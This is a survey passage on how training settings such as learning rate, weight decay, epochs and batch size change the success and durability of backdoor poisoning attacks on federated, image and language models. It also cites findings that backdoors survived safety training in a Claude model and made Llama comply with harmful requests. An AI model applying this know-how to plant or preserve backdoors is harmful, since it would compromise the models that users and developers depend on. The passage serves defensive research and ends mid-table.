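Raising the attacker's own learning rate also helped the attack in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), which concerns vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different features of the same examples. Lowering the rate hurt the attack more than raising it helped. In the paper's main threat model, the attacker follows the training protocol and so couldn't change the rate. The authors state that they relaxed this assumption for the learning-rate test, which is the kind of disclosure the control test calls for.

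### The update equation

Lachnit and Karame use a simple model of one training round to explain why the honest clients' learning rate matters. In the model, a share α of the clients is malicious, honest clients train at learning rate η, and malicious clients train at βη. The honest clients are treated as one large client with loss F_b on the main task, and the malicious clients as another with loss F_m, which is low when the backdoor works.

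Both groups start from the shared weights θ and take one gradient step on all of their data. The honest group's step is η∇F_b(θ) and the malicious group's is βη∇F_m(θ). The server then averages the two in proportion to the size of each group:

new θ = θ − (1 − α)η∇F_b(θ) − αβη∇F_m(θ)

The attack makes progress in this round if F_m is lower at the new weights than at the old ones.

Now suppose that the two gradients have equal size and point in opposite directions, so that whatever helps the main task harms the backdoor. Write g for the malicious gradient and −g for the honest one. The update becomes

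new θ = θ − η[αβ − (1 − α)]g

The model moves in the attacker's direction when the bracket is positive, which means αβ > 1 − α. If 10% of clients are malicious, the attacker needs β > 9, a learning rate more than nine times the honest clients' rate.

The honest learning rate η multiplies the whole bracket, so it cancels out of the condition. Doubling it makes each step twice as long but doesn't change whether the condition holds. If the steps are small enough for training to converge, the model settles where (1 − α)∇F_b + αβ∇F_m = 0, which doesn't depend on η either. The equation alone therefore doesn't support the claim that a higher honest rate weakens the attack.

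Lachnit and Karame give two reasons for the claim. One is that a higher honest rate makes honest updates larger and gives them more influence. This is right if the malicious rate stays fixed. The attacker needs a malicious rate above 9η, which is 0.45 when the honest rate η is 0.05 and 4.5 when it is 0.5. But when β is fixed, the malicious rate rises with the honest rate and the advantage disappears.

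It can reappear in practice because training diverges when the learning rate is too high, and an attacker whose rate is several times the honest one reaches that point first. Lachnit and Karame's experiments with DarkFed, an attack in which malicious clients have no real training data and use synthetic data, fit this explanation. The malicious rate that gave DarkFed its highest ASR was five times the honest rate when the honest rate was 0.05, but equal to it when the honest rate was 0.5. At high malicious rates, the gradients exploded and clean accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

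The condition β > 9 also predicts the success of real attacks poorly. A3FL's original settings have β = 1, and in Lachnit and Karame's setup, with 10% malicious clients and no defense, A3FL still averaged an ASR of 95.6% during the attack. A large network can learn a trigger while still classifying ordinary images correctly, so the two groups' gradients conflict in only some directions.

### A toy model and the regularizing effect

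Their other reason is that a high learning rate acts as a regularizer, which makes the network less likely to learn incidental patterns such as a trigger. The update equation does not include this effect, so they simulated training with a very small network.

The network receives two numbers between −1 and 1 and classifies which is larger. The malicious clients train it to give the wrong answer whenever the first number is larger and neither is negative. The model is a diagonal linear network with one hidden layer, in which each input passes through its own pair of weights. Honest and malicious clients both use batches of 64, momentum and two local epochs, so training is noisier than in the equation. Averaged over 200 rounds, the malicious loss rose with the honest learning rate. It also leveled off as β increased, so Lachnit and Karame conclude that the right honest rate can limit the attack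 regardless of the malicious rate.

The toy model exaggerates the conflict, however. A standard diagonal linear network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so the boundary between its two classes is a straight line. One straight line can't both separate the classes correctly and isolate the attacker's region, so the honest and malicious clients compete over where to put it, and any gain for one is a loss for the other. In a network that classifies photographs, both can largely achieve their goals.

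Non-federated training provides more direct evidence on regularization. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019) reports an experiment in which 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images carried patches that helped predict the label, much as a trigger does. One network trained at a small fixed rate of 0.004, and another started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30.

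On images without patches, the small-rate network was 69.9% accurate and the large-rate network 87.6%. The same recipes reached 65% and 76% when the networks trained on only 10,000 clean images, and 83% and 90% when they trained on the full clean dataset. The small-rate network learned little from the 40,000 patched images except the patches, while the large-rate network learned almost as much as it would have from clean data.

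This supports the idea that a low learning rate encourages reliance on an easy shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about backdoors. When the test images included patches, the large-rate network reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 90% with clean data, so it had learned to use the patches too. A high initial rate made the network learn the images but didn't stop it from learning the shortcut, which is all a backdoor attacker needs. The experiment measured accuracy, not ASR, so it doesn't show how often a patch would override an image's content.

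### Sweeping the honest rate

Lachnit and Karame then measured the effect on four recent attacks: A3FL, Chameleon, DarkFed and FCBA. Chameleon trains the network to represent poisoned images much as it represents images of the target class. FCBA splits the trigger into pieces and gives the malicious clients different combinations of them.

The experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and selected 10 clients per round. Each client had a somewhat different mix of classes. The honest clients' learning rate started at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 and fell by 0.1% per round. The attack ran from round 1,000 to round 1,200, and training continued for another 4,000 rounds. Each honest rate was tested with several learning rates for the malicious clients, and only the highest ASR was recorded, so the comparison already accounts for the attacker choosing a good rate.

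| Attack | Fall in maximum ASR during the attack | Fall in maximum ASR after the attack | Fall in maximum 50% lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 4.32 points | 27.61 points | 87.26% |
| Chameleon | 51.79 points | Never above 18% | 100% |
| DarkFed | 41.34 points | Never above 18% | 97.26% |
| FCBA | 32.33 points | Never above 18% | 100% |

The table shows the changes when the initial honest learning rate rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The second column gives ASR averaged over the attack window, and the third gives ASR averaged over the 4,000 later rounds. *BackFed* averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack, which gives a higher figure for an attack that starts slowly, so ASR values from the two setups aren't directly comparable.

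The honest clients' learning rate barely changed A3FL's success during the attack but greatly reduced what remained afterward. For the other three attacks, it reduced ASR during the attack by about 33 to 50 percentage points. Little of those three backdoors survived the attack at any honest learning rate, so the large percentage drops in their lifespans are small in absolute terms.

The sweep covers a different range from the A3FL schedule. After 1,000 rounds of decay, an honest clients' learning rate that started at 0.05 is still about 0.018, and one that started at 0.5 is about 0.18. Even the lowest rate in the sweep is about nine times the 0.002 at which A3FL's honest clients originally trained. A3FL's ASR during the attack changed little across the sweep, which shows that the attack is strong in this range but not how much of its published performance depended on the much lower rate.

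Lachnit and Karame fixed the random seeds for these experiments so that others could reproduce them, but results from fixed seeds don't show how much they would change with another seed. A gap of 30 to 50 points is unlikely to be noise, but the 4.32-point fall for A3FL could be.

They also ran the sweep on a basic attack in which malicious clients mislabel images that carry the trigger. Its maximum ASR fell by 13.15 points. The maximum ASR of IBA, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each input, fell by 7.63 points, but at every honest learning rate, IBA's 50% lifespan covered all 4,000 rounds for at least one malicious learning rate. They suggest that IBA's triggers can fool even a model with no backdoor, as adversarial examples do, in which case honest training would have no backdoor to erase.

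### The cost in clean accuracy

A server can't raise the learning rate indefinitely without hurting the main task. Lachnit and Karame report that an initial rate of 0.2 gave clean accuracy comparable to 0.05 while making the model significantly more robust. The table compares 0.05 with 0.5, so its figures are probably higher than what a server could gain without losing accuracy. For IBA, they report that the fall was 3.41 points at 0.2 and 7.63 at 0.5.

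The trade-off is worse on a harder dataset. With FCBA on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered maximum ASR by 19.5 points but also clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points. A server operator who tunes for accuracy would not choose the higher rate here, so a paper that tests FCBA at the lower rate is not necessarily favoring the attacker.

The effect went in the same direction in the other variations they tried. On CIFAR-10, the maximum ASR of FCBA fell by 39.9 points with MobileNetV2 and by 44.4 with VGG17, a much larger network. With a constant honest learning rate instead of a decaying one, the four main attacks followed the same pattern, and none kept an average ASR above 30% after the attack. But clean accuracy also fell more sharply as the rate rose, which is one reason not to treat a constant rate as neutral.

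Lachnit and Karame found that the honest clients' other settings, including batch size and the number of local epochs, also affect the attacks. They then searched for a combination that would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

### Training on one computer

Ordinary centralized training has no separate learning rate for malicious updates. The victim's learning rate applies to both poisoned and clean samples, so raising it also increases the size of the steps that install the backdoor. If the poisoned samples stay in the dataset throughout, no later phase of clean training erases the backdoor either. In that case, centralized training lacks both ways that honest clients resist a federated attack.

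Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested learning rates for face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with and without objects such as sunglasses and bandanas, mislabeled the photographs that contained a chosen object, and added them to the training set. The attacker controlled only this data. The researchers ran a grid search over learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and selected 0.00001 for VGG16, 0.0001 for ResNet-50 and 0.01 for DenseNet.

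In one study, a range of learning rates could install the backdoor, including those needed to fit the clean data. The victim would therefore have no learning rate that learned the faces but not the trigger. This is good evidence that the attack didn't depend on a carefully chosen setting. However, the plotted experiment used a poisoning rate of 25%, which is so high that the backdoor is easy to learn. The learning rate could matter much more for an attack with barely enough poison to work.

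### Fine-tuning a model that already has a backdoor

A victim can fine-tune a language model that is already poisoned or fine-tune a clean one on poisoned data. In the first case, a higher learning rate makes the victim's clean training erase the backdoor faster, similar to the results from federated learning.

Kurita and colleagues reported this effect in 2020. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) measured it on a dataset of film-review sentences for BERT, a language model commonly adapted for classification. According to the paper, people normally fine-tune BERT at a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005.

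At a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00002, all the tested backdoors worked. They began to fade at 0.00005, and at 0.00007 ASR fell below 50% for both plain poisoning and Kurita and colleagues' method. The paper's new attack, which poisons the network's layers individually, kept working until the rate was too high for BERT to learn the victim's task. In tests on three language tasks, *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) also found that ASR fell significantly as the fine-tuning learning rate rose, but warned that high rates may reduce clean performance.

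A paper that tests only at a learning rate of 0.00002 uses an ordinary setting, but one at the end of the ordinary range that favors the attacker. The rate also affects comparisons between attacks, which all look equally good at 0.00002 and show differences only when the victim trains at a higher rate.

### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

When the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the effect reverses and a higher learning rate helps the attacker. The main finding of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is that the number of poisoned samples matters far more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor all of them, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data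 as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues' appendices show that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs is constant only for a given learning rate. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of which contained a trigger phrase and an answer in German, to make the model answer in German whenever the trigger appeared. They varied the interface's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16. The attack needed 90 poisoned samples to exceed an ASR of 80% with a multiplier of 1, and 20 with a multiplier of 16.

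A researcher who tested 50 poisoned samples would therefore have reported a strong attack at one end of this range and a weaker one at the other. The learning rate also mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues fixed the learning-rate multiplier at 2 and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed to exceed 80% attack success stayed between 50 and 90.

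A simple explanation is that each poisoned sample moves the weights further when the learning rate is higher. The experiment used a batch size of 1 and a single pass through the data, so each poisoned sample caused exactly one step. If only the total length of these steps mattered, a rate 16 times higher would have cut the required number of poisoned samples from 90 to about 6. The actual number was 20, so the number of separate steps on poisoned data seems to matter as well. In the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and it also needed more poisoned samples as the learning rate fell.

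By the control test, a high multiplier is attacker-favorable here unless a victim tuning for the clean task would choose it.

Learning rate made less difference when Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They trained checkpoints from early, middle and late in the original run on up to ten batches of only poisoned samples. When all three checkpoints used the same low rate, each had a strong backdoor after four batches. When each used its original rate, the number was roughly the same, though the results were noisier for the earliest checkpoint, which had a higher rate. But at 1,024 samples per batch, four batches contain about 4,000 consecutive poisoned samples, which would hide most of the differences that appeared between 20 and 90 samples.

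The schedule matters when the poison isn't spread evenly through training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a constant learning rate of 0.00005 and at a rate that fell linearly from that value. When they mixed the poison randomly into the data, the two schedules gave similar results. When they put all the poison at the end, the attack worked well at the constant rate with at least 100 poisoned samples, but was much less successful with the declining rate. If the rate falls to zero, it averages 5% of its starting value over the last tenth of training, so poison that arrives then has little effect.

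In A3FL, by contrast, a low rate during the attack helped the attacker, because it applied to the honest clients who would otherwise have erased the backdoor. The two results are consistent because a low rate preserves what the model has already learned, including a backdoor, and makes it harder to teach the model anything new. For an attacker who can only contribute data, the result for evenly mixed poison is usually the relevant one, since the victim normally shuffles the dataset and the attacker can't control when the model sees the poison.

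## Weight decay, training length, batch size and model capacity

A network that learns a backdoor is learning a second task from very few examples. In the white-square example, it learns from 500 images that a square means "airplane", and from the other 49,500 to recognize objects. Any setting that limits how much a small group of examples can influence the model should slow backdoor learning more than object recognition. Strong weight decay, short training and a small network all limit this influence. Batch size and momentum are harder to classify, because their effect depends on whether the training includes the poisoned images or counteracts them.

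### How weight decay acts on a trigger

Weight decay adds a term to every training step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay, then without momentum

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient + λ × old weights) = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × gradient

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and weight decay of λ = 0.0005, each step shrinks every weight by 0.005%, or about 2% over an epoch of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Momentum of 0.9 raises the shrinkage per epoch to about 18%. A weight therefore stays large only if enough training examples keep pushing it up.

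Whether a few poisoned examples can do this depends on the trigger. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "airplane". Let δ be the list of changes that the trigger makes to the pixels and ‖δ‖ its overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). To raise the score by an amount m, the weights need a component of size at least m/‖δ‖ in the direction of δ. Weight decay is equivalent to a penalty of (λ/2) × ‖weights‖² on the loss, so this component costs

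(λ/2) × m² / ‖δ‖²

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a white 3-by-3 square on a black background has ‖δ‖ of about 5.2, counting all three color channels. A faint pattern that changes every value in the image by 8/255 has ‖δ‖ of about 1.7, so producing the same change in score incurs about nine times the weight decay penalty. Doubling the side of the square cuts its penalty to a quarter. The benefit of fitting the poison is proportional to the poisoning rate. Weight decay should therefore weaken backdoors most when the trigger is faint or the poisoning rate is low, and have little effect on a high-contrast patch in 10% of the images. Deep networks complicate this prediction because many of their layers rescale their outputs, which cancels some of the weight shrinkage.

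### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how easily a model picks up a backdoor under different settings. They trained models to minimize

loss on clean data + b × loss on poisoned data + λ × penalty on weight size

where b runs from 0 (the poison has no influence) to 1 (it counts fully). The backdoor learning curve plots L, the model's loss on triggered test inputs, against b. L is low when the model gives the attacker's label. If the curve drops steeply at the start, even a slight influence from the poison is enough to install the backdoor. The *backdoor learning slope* turns this initial steepness into one number:

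slope = −(2/π) × arctan(dL/db at b = 0)

The arctangent keeps the result between −1 and 1. A slope near 1 means the model learns the backdoor almost immediately, and a slope near 0 means it hardly learns it.

The derivative has a formula that requires no training on poisoned data:

dL/db = −(gradient of L) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the poisoned training data)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in each direction. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, adds the same constant to H in every direction, so H⁻¹ shrinks and the curve flattens. The effect is largest in directions where H was small because the clean data barely constrain them. A trigger that never appears in clean images tends to lie in such a direction, so weight decay can weaken a backdoor without much harm to the main task.

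Cinà and colleagues tested three kinds of linear classifier and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. A parameter γ sets how sharply those boundaries can bend. Each model learned to separate two classes, such as sevens from ones, airplanes from frogs, or trucks from tench (a fish), using 1,500 training images, 10% of them poisoned. The trigger was a 3-by-3 patch on handwritten digits, an 8-by-8 patch on CIFAR-10 images, and a pattern spread over the whole picture on images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained the linear models with ten values of λ and the RBF models with 50 combinations of λ and γ.

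Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed. For the curved model, these were settings with strong regularization (a large λ) and a small γ. Cinà and colleagues confirmed this by training that model on poisoned data across the whole grid for two of the class pairs. For the linear models, they describe the resistant region as lying among "low-regularized classifiers". This is probably a slip, because it contradicts their curves and their advice to regularize as much as possible.

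Doubling the patch's side length or making the whole-image pattern more visible shrank the resistant region, as the cost formula predicts. An attacker can therefore offset some of the victim's regularization with a larger or more visible trigger, though someone is more likely to notice it.

This is good evidence that regularization slows backdoors in simple models. The experiments all used two-class problems, mostly with a high poisoning rate, and none varied weight decay in deep networks.

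### Epochs and network size

For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues varied the number of epochs and the network size instead. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, both pretrained on other images, on all ten Imagenette classes using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Network | Epochs | ASR with 5% poison | ASR with 15% poison | Clean accuracy with 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
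| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% |

With 5% poison, training for five times as long raised ASR by 9 to 11 points, and using the larger network raised it by 28 to 30. With 15% poison, the longer training added less than a point and the larger network about six. Training settings matter most when the attacker has barely enough poison, and papers that advertise a low poisoning rate run their tests under those conditions.

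Clean accuracy rose along with ASR in this table, so no setting made these networks both more accurate and more resistant. A victim who tuned for accuracy would have picked ResNet-50 and 50 epochs, the easiest combination to attack. By the control test, long training is therefore not attacker-favorable here, and stopping at ten epochs would have understated the threat.

The backdoor learning slope is not very informative for networks. The formula is unstable for them, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by raising b slightly and measuring the change in loss. Every network scored above 0.995, including the ResNet-18 with an ASR of only 42%. Part of the problem is that the arctangent compresses large values, so derivatives of about −140 and −800 give slopes of 0.9955 and 0.9992.

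Truong and colleagues also compared NasNet with its smaller version, NasNet-Mobile, and the larger network was not always easier to attack. The black square worked 65% of the time on NasNet and 33% on NasNet-Mobile for the flower photographs, and 74% and 67% on CIFAR-10. The faint gray stripes worked better on the smaller network on CIFAR-10, at 79% compared with 63% on NasNet. NasNet-Mobile also trained for about nine epochs longer on average, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training length.

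Epoch counts vary widely between papers. Truong and colleagues' runs lasted 15 to 27 epochs on average, Cinà and colleagues used 10 or 50, and BackdoorBench defaults to 100. Each poisoned image is used once per epoch, so 500 poisoned images are used 7,500 times over 15 epochs and 50,000 times over 100. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because short runs usually start from pretrained networks, which need less training. But two papers that both report "1% poison" may still differ greatly in how much they trained the network on the trigger.

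### Regularizers that act on the last layers

None of the four regularizers that Truong and colleagues tested is weight decay. All of them act on the network's final layers. Besides Manifold Mixup, they were:

- **Logit squeezing** penalizes large output scores.
- **Contrastive loss** pulls the internal representations of two images together if they have the same label and pushes them apart if they don't.
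- **Soft nearest neighbors loss** does something similar for whole batches, by comparing each image's distance to images with the same label and to those with other labels.

Soft nearest neighbors loss lowered ASR most. It also had the widest spread across its 50 runs, so a single run could have made it look much better or much worse than its average. All three methods slightly reduced clean accuracy. Truong and colleagues conclude that some forms of regularization have no effect on ASR or raise it slightly, which by elimination must refer to Manifold Mixup.

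The result is fairly solid for the one trigger, network and dataset tested, since each average covers ten models for each of five target classes. It doesn't extend to weight decay, which the paper lists among the methods still to test.

### Federated learning, where more clean training helps the defender

In Cinà and colleagues' experiments, more epochs meant more training on the poisoned samples. In federated learning, the honest clients have no poisoned data, so their extra training works against the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame varied the honest clients' settings one at a time, in the same setup as their learning-rate sweep.

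Two of these settings, the number of local epochs and the batch size, act mainly through the number of steps a client takes before sending its update:

steps per round = local epochs × (images on the client ÷ batch size, rounded down)

With CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, each holds about 500 images. With batches of 64, a client takes 14 steps per round for two local epochs and 140 for twenty. With two epochs, batches of 128 give 6 steps and batches of 32 give 30. More steps move a client's model further from the shared model toward the client's own data, which overwrites more of the backdoor. Smaller batches also make the steps noisier, which has a regularizing effect.

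The next table gives the fall in each attack's maximum ASR, in percentage points, while the attack was running. As before, the maximum is over several settings for the malicious clients.

| Honest clients' setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Fall in maximum 50% lifespan | Cost in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 | Over 91% | Under 3 points (FCBA: up to 6.3) |
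| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Unstable | Over 70% | Under 1 point (FCBA: unstable) |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 | 47% to 85% | Up to 24.8 points |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 62% to 100% | Up to 2.4 points (FCBA: up to 6.2) |

FCBA has no usable figure for the effect of batch size because its malicious clients scale up their updates. At some batch sizes, this scaling reduced the shared model's clean accuracy to 10%.

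Weight decay had little effect during the attack but a large one afterward. A3FL's maximum ASR fell by 1.8 points while the malicious clients were active, but its average over the later rounds fell by up to 35.1 points and its lifespan by 95.6%. The update rule suggests that malicious clients keep rebuilding the weights that respond to the trigger during the attack, but that once they leave, training on clean data does little to maintain those weights and weight decay shrinks them at every step. Reporting ASR only during the attack would miss almost all of this effect.

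Batch size also changed which attacks looked durable. Chameleon's ASR after the attack was 42.2 points lower when honest clients used batches of 32 instead of 128, so it must have been at least 42% with batches of 128. In the learning-rate sweep, which used batches of 64, it never exceeded 18%.

Raising momentum has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. If successive gradients point the same way, momentum of μ multiplies the step by up to 1/(1 − μ), which is 5 for μ = 0.8 and 100 for μ = 0.99. A client that takes 14 steps per round never reaches a factor of 100, but its steps still become much longer. Momentum of 0.99 is not a sensible setting because it lowers clean accuracy by up to 24.8 points, so the momentum row overstates what a defender could gain.

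Lachnit and Karame then pooled their results in a linear regression. The honest clients' learning rate and local epochs had a statistically significant effect on ASR during the attack. After the attack, weight decay and batch size were significant as well. Momentum was not significant for either period or for lifespan. The regression explained only 16% to 19% of the variation and did not include the type of attack as a variable, so it is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. As in the learning-rate sweep, differences of a point or two could be noise.

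Network size also affected FCBA's maximum lifespan. VGG17 has about 74 times as many parameters as the ResNet-20 in the main experiments, and FCBA's maximum lifespan was much longer on VGG17 at the lowest honest learning rate. The gap narrowed at higher rates.

Of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame surveyed, ten set the honest clients' weight decay to 0.0005, in the middle of the range they tested. Three used 0.0001, the end that favors the attacker, and one used none. Nearly every paper trains for two local epochs, the value in the sweep that most favors the attacker. That choice is defensible, since training for 20 epochs changed clean accuracy by less than three points for most attacks and requires ten times as much computation from each client per round. But it means that the attacks perform close to their best in the standard setup.

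### Opposite directions in the two kinds of training

The effect of a setting on ASR can thus reverse depending on whether the training it governs contains poison.

| Setting, when increased | Victim trains on the poisoned data | Honest clients train on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | ASR falls. Firm for simple models, not varied for deep networks in these studies | ASR falls slightly during the attack and sharply after it. Consistent across four attacks |
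| Epochs | ASR rises when poison is scarce. Two networks on one dataset, with no measure of spread | ASR falls. Large and consistent across four attacks |
| Batch size | Probably falls, but only indirect evidence | ASR rises. Clear for three attacks, unstable for the fourth |
| Momentum | Not varied in these studies | ASR falls, but not significantly in the regression |
| Network size | ASR usually rises, with one clear reversal | The backdoor lasts longer. One attack |

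Souly and colleagues provide indirect evidence on batch size from resumed Pythia pretraining. They varied the share of poison in the poisoned batches from 10% to 50% and found that the attack needed more poisoned samples at higher shares. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and that denser batches use up the poison in fewer steps. Larger batches would also use up a fixed amount of poison in fewer steps. They saw the difference only when each batch held many poisoned samples, which they consider unlikely in a real attack.

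### Reading ASR at the peak or at the end

ASR changes during training, so an author also has to decide when to measure it. When the poisoned samples stay in the training set throughout, every epoch reinforces the backdoor and ASR usually doesn't decline steadily, but it can still jump from one epoch to the next.

Truong and colleagues measured ASR when early stopping ended training, and the stopping point depended only on validation accuracy. In one test they used a fully opaque trigger that covered the whole image, so every triggered test image was identical and ASR could only be 0% or 100%. One configuration scored 0%, which they blame partly on noise at that stopping point. The same attack might have scored 100% if training had ended an epoch earlier or later.

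An attacker who publishes models can save a copy after every epoch and release the best one, just as they can choose the best random seed, so the peak attack success rate is a fair figure for that attacker. In data-only poisoning, the victim keeps either the last model or the one with the best validation accuracy, so reporting the peak in effect lets the attacker choose when the victim stops training.

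### Clean training after the poison stops

ASR usually falls if the victim continues training on clean data. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. For the black square trigger on ResNet-50, ASR fell from 75% to 8% on the flower photographs and from 74% to 4% on CIFAR-10, with almost no change in accuracy. NasNet kept an ASR of 18% on the flowers. Retraining also did not always work against high-opacity triggers that covered the whole image, which again suggests that bold triggers are harder to remove.

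Souly and colleagues tested several kinds of clean training on language models. Two of these used "simulated alignment", in which the model learns to answer German questions in English. This directly opposes their backdoor, which makes the model switch to German.

| Poisoned model | Clean training afterward | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, poisoned midway through pretraining | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | Slow decline from nearly 100% |
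| Pythia, five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining | The rest of the original schedule, about 1,000 steps | Slow, roughly logarithmic decline |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poisoned at the start of fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless samples | Nearly zero |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, poisoned through fine-tuning | 100 samples of simulated alignment | Below 30% |
| Pythia, poisoned during pretraining | 2,000 samples of simulated alignment | Nearly zero |

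Because the decline is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same amount of ASR, so ordinary pretraining erases a backdoor slowly. In the second experiment, it also made the backdoor harder to find. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining quickly stopped this, while the real trigger kept working.

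The Llama result took about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 32, although a figure caption gives 32,000 steps. Simulated alignment worked with far less data, probably because each sample corrects the backdoor's behavior directly, while ordinary text does so only incidentally.

These results make ASR measured right after poisoning a poor guide to ASR in the released model, since language models normally go through instruction and safety training before release. Souly and colleagues say they didn't test realistic post-training. They point to earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors in an Anthropic Claude model survived standard safety training, particularly when the model was large. Clean training may therefore erase less of a backdoor in frontier models than in the smaller ones tested here.

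Backdoors with equal ASR at the end of poisoning can also differ in durability. In the midway Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and all three reached an ASR of almost 100%. The ASRs then fell at different rates, and one that dropped faster than another at first was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last.

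## How far the defender's own tuning can lower attack success

A victim can choose the learning rate, weight decay and batch size to make a model resist backdoors as well as classify accurately. But the victim doesn't know which trigger to expect, or whether anyone has poisoned the data at all. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes a method that works without this knowledge. It extends hyperparameter search, the automated trial of many training settings that engineers already run to raise accuracy.

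### The resistance point

ASR by itself is a poor measure of resistance because most models reach 100% if the attacker poisons enough data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure how much poison the attacker needs instead. They train models at many poisoning rates and plot ASR against the rate. The curve starts near zero, climbs steeply over a transition range, and then levels off. The *resistance point* is the poisoning rate at the curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. In their experiments they use a simpler version:

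resistance point = poisoning rate at which ASR reaches half of its maximum

Their attacker can only contribute training data, for example through many fake accounts, so the resources an attack needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned samples. Tripling the resistance point about triples the resources needed.

Every attack has its own curve, and the victim can't test them all, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a stand-in backdoor that is very easy to learn. It overwrites a continuous 5% of the input with a fixed random pattern and changes the label to one chosen in advance. On CIFAR-10, this is about 154 of an image's 3,072 values, or roughly five rows of pixels in one color channel. Realistic attacks use smaller or fainter triggers, keep the labels plausible, or teach the model something more complicated. All of these should require more poison, so the stand-in's resistance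 point serves as a lower bound on theirs.

An attacker could get below the floor with a larger trigger, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such attacks pointless because an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to fool an unpoisoned model, already works when it covers 2% to 10% of the image. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since computing such a patch normally takes access to the model or a similar one, and a data poisoner may have neither.

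### The four stages

1. The victim searches for accurate settings in the usual way. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models for this.
2. An audit finds the resistance point of the most accurate settings. They trained 27 models, raising the poisoning rate exponentially from 0.001% to 1%.
3. The victim poisons the training data with the stand-in at twice that resistance point and searches again, this time for settings that keep clean accuracy high and the stand-in's ASR low. They trained 360 models.
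4. Another audit finds the resistance point of the new settings, using test images that played no part in either search.

The factor of two in the third stage is a compromise. Below the resistance point, the trigger fails under almost any settings, so the search has nothing to optimize. Far above it, only settings that also ruin clean accuracy can stop the backdoor.

The third stage produces a Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both goals. The engineer can choose a point on it by hand or combine the goals into one score:

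score = α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × ASR of the stand-in

To set α, the engineer decides how large a loss of clean accuracy, a, is acceptable for a cut in ASR of size b, and computes α = b/(a + b). Someone who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut ASR by 100 points gets α = 100/103, or about 0.971. (The paper prints 0.967, which looks like an arithmetic slip.)

For CIFAR-10, the search covered batch size, weight decay, learning rate, momentum, optimizer and schedule. It also covered three simple regularizers, which were clipping large gradients, adding noise to gradients, and randomly changing some training labels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then estimated how much of the variation in results came from each setting. The optimizer accounted for 36% of the variation in clean accuracy but only 5% of the variation in the stand-in's ASR. No single setting accounted for more than 7% of the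 variation in ASR, and all nine together accounted for 37%. Most of the rest presumably comes from combinations of settings, which a sweep of one setting at a time would miss.

### Gains and costs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the search on four image tasks with a ResNet-18 and on one language task, RTE, with BERT. In RTE the model decides whether one passage of text implies another. The sample counts below follow from the size of each dataset.

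| Task | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned samples at that point | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
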